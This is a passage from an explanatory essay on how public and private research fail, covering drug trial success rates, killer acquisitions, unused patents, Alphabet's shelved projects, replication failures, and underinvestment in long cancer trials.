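| Benefit per dollar, all projects | $1.64 | $3.00 |

If we count failed projects, B's benefit per dollar was almost twice A's, because fewer of its projects failed and it spent less on each one that did. Failures can have value too. If A published what went wrong and each report saved other researchers $20 million, its benefit would rise to $1.96 per dollar.

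Nobody has a full list of failures for either side. Drug trials come closest, because companies have to register most of them.

### How often new drugs fail

Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, analysed 10,954 drug programmes from 2014 to 2023, where a programme means one drug for one disease. About 47.3% passed Phase I, which mainly tests safety. Of those that went on, 28% passed Phase II, usually the first real test of whether a drug works, and 55% passed the large Phase III trials. Regulators approved 91.8% of the rest. The chance of getting through every stage was therefore

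0.473 × 0.28 × 0.55 × 0.918 = 6.7%

An analysis published in 2014 had put it at 10.4%. Some of the fall may be good news, because companies now give up sooner, and a failure in Phase I costs far less than one in Phase III. The Phase I pass rate fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to under 40% in 2021–23. But the Phase III pass rate has dropped as well.

*Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher success rate, 14.3%, for 18 large companies between 2006 and 2022. Schuhmacher's team counted each active ingredient once. If a company tests a drug against four diseases and wins approval for one, that is one success out of one by their method and one out of four by Chancellor's. Large companies also get many of their new drugs from small ones, so some of the failed attempts to develop such drugs may have happened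 at companies outside the study.

A company's research can be good even if its success rate is low. AbbVie had the lowest rate of the 18 companies, at 8.1%, but it sold Humira, an arthritis drug with total sales of nearly $200 billion.

Most failed drugs fail because they don't work or aren't safe. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, reviewed six decades of studies and attributed 77% of failures to biological causes like these. The rest were commercial decisions or had no stated reason. Several members of the team belong to groups that oppose animal testing, so they have an interest in showing that animal tests predict human results poorly. The team also reports that failures account for roughly 75% of R&D costs. Schuhmacher and colleagues cite an R&D cost of $6.1 billion per new drug, of which about $4.6 billion would then have gone to drugs that failed.

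AI has not yet changed the drug industry's overall success rate. Roland (2026) reports in *Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal on AI-Enabled Programs* that AI-enabled drugs from small companies passed Phase I 75% of the time, well above similar companies' other drugs. The AI-enabled drugs did about as well as the others in Phase II, so a larger share should get through both phases. But the group is small, few of the drugs in it have finished Phase III, and success rates for the whole industry are the same as a year earlier.

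### Learning from a rival's failure

When a company's drug fails, its rivals learn something without paying for the trial. In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) measured how companies respond to these failures, using data on drugs in Phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. A rival's failure could make a company more likely to continue developing its own drug, because it has one fewer competitor, or less likely, because the two drugs may work in the same way.

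| The rival's failed drug | Change in the rate at which companies dropped their own |
|---|---|
| Same disease, same biological mechanism | More than doubled |
| Different disease, same mechanism | +18% |
| Same disease, different mechanism | No change on average |

Companies evidently treated a rival's failure more as a warning than as the loss of a competitor. In 2018 Incyte announced the failure of a cancer drug that blocked an enzyme called IDO. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of its own IDO-blocking drug, and Bristol-Myers Squibb ended three trials of another, which it had acquired in a $1.25 billion deal.

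Two similar drugs might also fail at about the same time for the same reason, without either company learning from the other. Several checks by Krieger make this unlikely to explain the results. He estimates that if companies had not learned from each other's failures, they would have run Phase II trials for 3.7% longer in total, and that this learning moved more than $2 billion to other uses. This is a real spillover from failure, though some of the abandoned drugs might have worked.

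### Buying a rival's project to end it

A company can also stop a competing drug by buying it. Questcor sold Acthar, which treats a dangerous form of epilepsy called infantile spasms, and had no American competitor. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Acthar's price rose from $40 a vial in 2001 to more than $34,000. In 2013 Questcor bought the American rights to Synacthen, a synthetic alternative, and didn't develop it.

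In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) looked for the same behaviour in the records of more than 16,000 drug projects. They called an acquired project overlapping if the buyer already had a drug, or was developing one, that treated the same kind of disease in the same way. Overlapping projects were 23.4% less likely to continue after the purchase than other acquired projects. Before the purchase, the two groups had progressed at the same rate.

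The gap appeared mainly when the buyer had few competitors and its own patent had years left to run, as Arrow's argument about monopolists would predict. Overlapping deals also clustered just below the price at which companies must notify the FTC.

Innocent reasons for dropping a project don't seem to explain the gap. It was also there for start-ups with only one drug, where the buyer couldn't have been keeping the best drug and ending weaker ones. Only 22% of the start-ups' inventors ended up working for the buyer, and those who did weren't more productive afterwards, which suggests that buyers weren't after the staff. The overlapping projects also hadn't been in trouble before the sale.

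Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions they studied, or 46 to 63 a year, were made to end a project. Stopping the practice would increase the industry's rate of drug development by more than 4%. They don't conclude that the practice makes society worse off overall, because the hope of selling to a big company may persuade people to found start-ups. Patients who would have taken the abandoned drugs still lose out. A public funder has no product to protect, so it lacks this motive to end a project.

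### Patents that nobody uses

Shelved inventions are also common outside the drug industry. *Win, lose or draw?* (Walsh, 2016) reports a survey of American inventors about "triadic" patents, which cover the same invention in the United States, Europe and Japan. Owners had put 55% of these patents to commercial use. Another 17% were unused and held at least partly to keep competitors out, including just 3% held solely for that purpose. The remaining 28% were unused for other reasons, so plain failure seems more common than blocking.

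European figures suggest more blocking. Mundell (2006), covering a European Commission report in European Voice, wrote that about a third of patents were unused and that roughly half of those were blocking patents. Torrisi, Gambardella and colleagues (2016), in *Used, Blocking and Sleeping Patents*, also found that owners neither used nor traded a substantial share of patents. The surveys rely on people's stated motives, and an owner may prefer to call a failed invention strategic.

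An unused patent still has some value, because anyone can read it. It does more harm when it stops a competitor from making something useful than when it covers a bad idea.

Universities rarely make products, so their patents usually go unused unless a company wants a licence. The usual national totals don't show how many patents are never licensed, because they count patents and licences separately and one licence can cover several patents. Supporters of the Bayh-Dole Act often pointed out that companies had licensed fewer than 5% of the roughly 28,000 patents the government held. The legal scholar Rebecca Eisenberg objected in 1996 that many of these came from defence contractors, which could have kept the rights but hadn't wanted them. The 5% figure therefore mostly described inventions that companies had already passed up.

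In a survey of 62 American universities, Richard Jensen and Marie Thursby (2001) found that only about 12% of inventions were ready for commercial use when companies licensed them. Many universities require licensees to show progress, partly to stop companies from licensing inventions just to shelve them.

### What Alphabet left behind

Alphabet's research division, X, takes on risky engineering projects and closes many of them. Loon, which began there in 2011, used balloons in the stratosphere to provide internet access. It connected people in Puerto Rico after a hurricane in 2017 and started a commercial service in Kenya in 2020. Alphabet closed Loon in January 2021 because it couldn't get costs low enough. Mobile networks had also reached many of the people Loon was meant to serve.

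Makani built kites that carried propellers and generated electricity as they flew in circles. It started in 2006 and received about $3 million from ARPA-E, the US government's energy research agency, before Google bought it in 2013. Alphabet, Google's parent company, stopped funding it in 2020, after a test off the coast of Norway.

As at Xerox PARC, both projects left a lot that others could use after the company lost interest in the original work. Makani released a report of more than 1,000 pages, along with its software and flight logs, and promised not to enforce its patents. Loon published a book of lessons and data from its flights. Loon's engineers and Google researchers had already described in Nature how they trained software to steer the balloons. Taara, which became an independent company in 2025, uses laser links first developed to connect Loon's balloons.

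Alphabet didn't publish what either project cost, so outsiders can't work out whether they were worth the money. Alphabet gave up little by sharing, since it was leaving both businesses. A drug company that drops one drug may still be working on a similar one, so it has more reason to keep quiet.

### Academic findings that others can't repeat

University projects can fail less visibly, by publishing a wrong result. In biomedicine, Florian Prinz and colleagues at Bayer reported in 2011 that in-house results matched the published findings in only 20% to 25% of 67 projects. A year later, Glenn Begley and Lee Ellis wrote that scientists at Amgen had confirmed six of 53 landmark papers, mostly about cancer.

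If these rates are typical, companies waste a lot of money on false leads from public research. But neither company named most of the papers or released the full data, so nobody could check whether the original work or the repeat was at fault. Amgen's scientists had signed agreements with some of the original laboratories not to disclose contrary results. Both sets of papers were also unusual, because companies try to repeat surprising findings that might lead to a drug, and surprising findings are more likely to be wrong.

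Later projects did the same work publicly. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, whose main results came out in 2021, planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers but completed only 50, from 23 papers. None of the 193 had a published description complete enough for others to repeat it without asking the original researchers. Where the original experiment had reported an effect, the repeat typically found one 85% smaller. About 46% of the effects were replicated, judging by several tests combined.

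In 2025, a group of Brazilian laboratories reported the results of valid repeats of 47 experiments from Brazilian biomedical papers. Between 15% and 45% succeeded, depending on the definition of success.

A failed repeat doesn't prove that the first result was false. Western scientists took about 20 years to match the Russian measurement of sapphire, and experiments on cells can be at least as hard to repeat. Still, missing know-how alone can't easily explain effects that shrink by 85%.

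This evidence can't show that academic research is less reliable than company research, because nobody has run such a project on results that companies keep to themselves. Phase II trials are a rough test of the ideas behind company drugs, and 72% fail it. Many of those ideas came from universities, but companies chose to pursue them.

### Nuclear aircraft and Solyndra

From 1946 to 1961 the US government tried to build a nuclear-powered aircraft that could stay in the air for days. A bomber carried a working reactor on test flights in the 1950s, but the reactor never powered the plane. The shielding that protected the crew was very heavy, and a crash could have spread radioactive material. When President Kennedy cancelled the programme, he told Congress that it had taken 15 years and about $1 billion and that a useful aircraft was still a remote prospect.

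General Electric and Pratt & Whitney did much of the engineering under contract, so they wouldn't lose their own money if the aircraft never flew. Charles Hitch made this complaint about how the Air Force bought planes.

The nuclear aircraft programme did produce some useful research. Oak Ridge National Laboratory built a small molten-salt reactor for it and later developed the idea for power stations. The United States dropped that work too, but published the reports, and Chinese engineers drew on them for an experimental reactor in the Gobi Desert that first ran in 2023. This probably does not justify the aircraft programme, since the government could have studied molten-salt reactors separately for less money.

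Solyndra, a maker of solar panels, is a more famous failure but a worse example of public research. In 2009 the Department of Energy guaranteed a $535 million loan to build its factory. Cheaper silicon made ordinary panels much harder to compete with, and the company went bankrupt in 2011. Building a factory isn't R&D by the OECD's definition, so Solyndra is evidence about government lending rather than research. Private investors had also put about $1 billion into the company.

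The same department lent Tesla $465 million, which Tesla repaid early. Gazzani and colleagues warn that people who look only at a success like Google will reach very different conclusions about public funding from people who look only at a failure like Solyndra. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, estimated that all the department's loans and guarantees together would cost taxpayers a net $2.2 billion or so. That estimate doesn't include the benefits to society from the cars, power stations and panels.

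### Who stops sooner, and who explains why

Supporters of company research expect companies to drop bad projects sooner than governments do. The nuclear aircraft and Solyndra both fit that expectation. In early 2011, the Department of Energy agreed to let new private lenders be repaid first if they kept Solyndra going, but the company failed within months.

But some companies keep weak projects going too long. Ilan Guedj and David Scharfstein (2004) studied cancer drugs and found that young companies were more likely than mature ones to move a drug from Phase I into Phase II, where the young companies' drugs did much worse. They suspected that managers with only one promising drug didn't want to abandon it. A large company with 20 other drugs can drop one without closing. The discipline that supporters credit to profit may therefore depend partly on a company having other projects.

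There is less evidence on when academics abandon projects. A research grant usually lasts a fixed number of years, and a scientist who sees early that an idea won't work has little reason to return the money. But she can often move to a better question, which may be a good use of the rest of the grant.

Companies usually announce when they stop developing a drug, but their explanations range from detailed to almost uninformative. Krieger also found "zombie" projects, which companies neither advanced nor officially ended. Detailed results may appear years later or never, so a rival may not know whether a drug failed because the whole approach was wrong or because that molecule had an unrelated side effect.

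Academics also leave failures unreported. Annie Franco, Neil Malhotra and Gabor Simonovits (2014) followed 221 social science experiments run through the same NSF-funded survey programme. Researchers never wrote up about 65% of the experiments that found no effect, compared with 4% of those with strong results. Many said they had lost interest or assumed no journal would publish the work.

In clinical trials, where both face similar rules, companies have a better record of reporting results than public research institutions. Since 2017 American regulations have required sponsors to post results for most trials after Phase I, even if the drug never reaches the market. Nicholas DeVito and colleagues reported in 2020 that sponsors had posted results for only 64% of the trials that were due to report them. Companies met the deadline more often than universities and hospitals did. They have staff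 who deal with regulators, while a university may have nobody responsible for this. Public research is therefore not always more open about failure than company research.

### Research that nobody starts

A project that never begins leaves no trial record, patent or investor losses, so it is the hardest kind of loss to measure. Some projects don't start because nobody can tell in advance whether they are good. Frankel, Krieger and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment*, found that novel drug candidates were more likely than near-copies to inspire later successful drugs, but near-copies are easier to evaluate. A company keeps the benefit of easier evaluation, while much of the benefit of inspiring later drugs goes to its rivals.

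Grant committees can be cautious too. Kevin Boudreau and colleagues (2016) had 142 scientists judge proposals at an American medical school, and the scientists gave lower scores to highly novel ones.

Other projects don't start because they would take too long. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, looked for evidence of this in cancer trials from 1973 to 2011. A trial usually has to show that a cancer drug helps patients live longer, so it takes longer if the patients would have survived for years anyway. One company-funded trial for advanced prostate cancer followed patients for a median of 12.8 months and took three years. Another, for early prostate cancer, was funded by the government's National Cancer Institute. It followed patients for a median of 9.1 years and took 18 years.

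Long trials are much less attractive to companies because patents last 20 years and companies usually file them before trials begin. A three-year trial would leave up to 17 years of protected sales, but an 18-year trial would leave only two, although American law can restore up to five years of lost time. Managers may also care too much about quick results.

| Patients | Five-year survival | Trials open to them |
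|---|---|---|
| Cancer that has spread to distant organs | About 10% | Nearly 12,000 |
| Cancer still in one place | About 70% | Just over 6,000 |

Only about 500 trials tested ways to prevent cancer. These counts alone don't prove that companies avoid long projects, because early cancer might offer fewer scientific opportunities. Budish and colleagues therefore looked at cancers for which regulators accept an earlier sign of success than survival, such as the disappearance of leukaemia cells from the blood. Among those cancers, the ones with longer survival times did not have fewer trials. This suggests that the length of trials, rather than a lack of scientific opportunities, discouraged companies.

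They also found that both public and private funders ran fewer trials where patients survived longer, but the drop was significantly steeper for private funders. All six drugs and other products that regulators had approved to prevent cancer relied on either publicly funded trials or an earlier sign of success.

The team estimated how much research and patient survival would have improved if long trials had been as quick as the others. For Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 alone, the estimated loss was about 890,000 years of life, worth $89 billion at $100,000 per year. This figure is rough because it assumes that extra trials of early cancers would have produced useful treatments at a predictable rate. Companies aren't solely responsible for the loss, since public funders also avoided long trials to some extent and even an ideal funder would prefer faster results.

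Heidi Williams, one of the economists, said the finding "doesn't mean that the private firms are doing anything wrong", according to Medical Xpress (2015). The firms were responding to the rules. Starting a drug's patent term when it goes on sale would help if patents are the main cause, but not if managers are impatient, and the study can't separate these causes. Public money for long trials would help in either case. If regulators accepted earlier signs of success, research would speed up whoever pays for it, but they would also approve some drugs that shrink tumours without helping anyone live longer.
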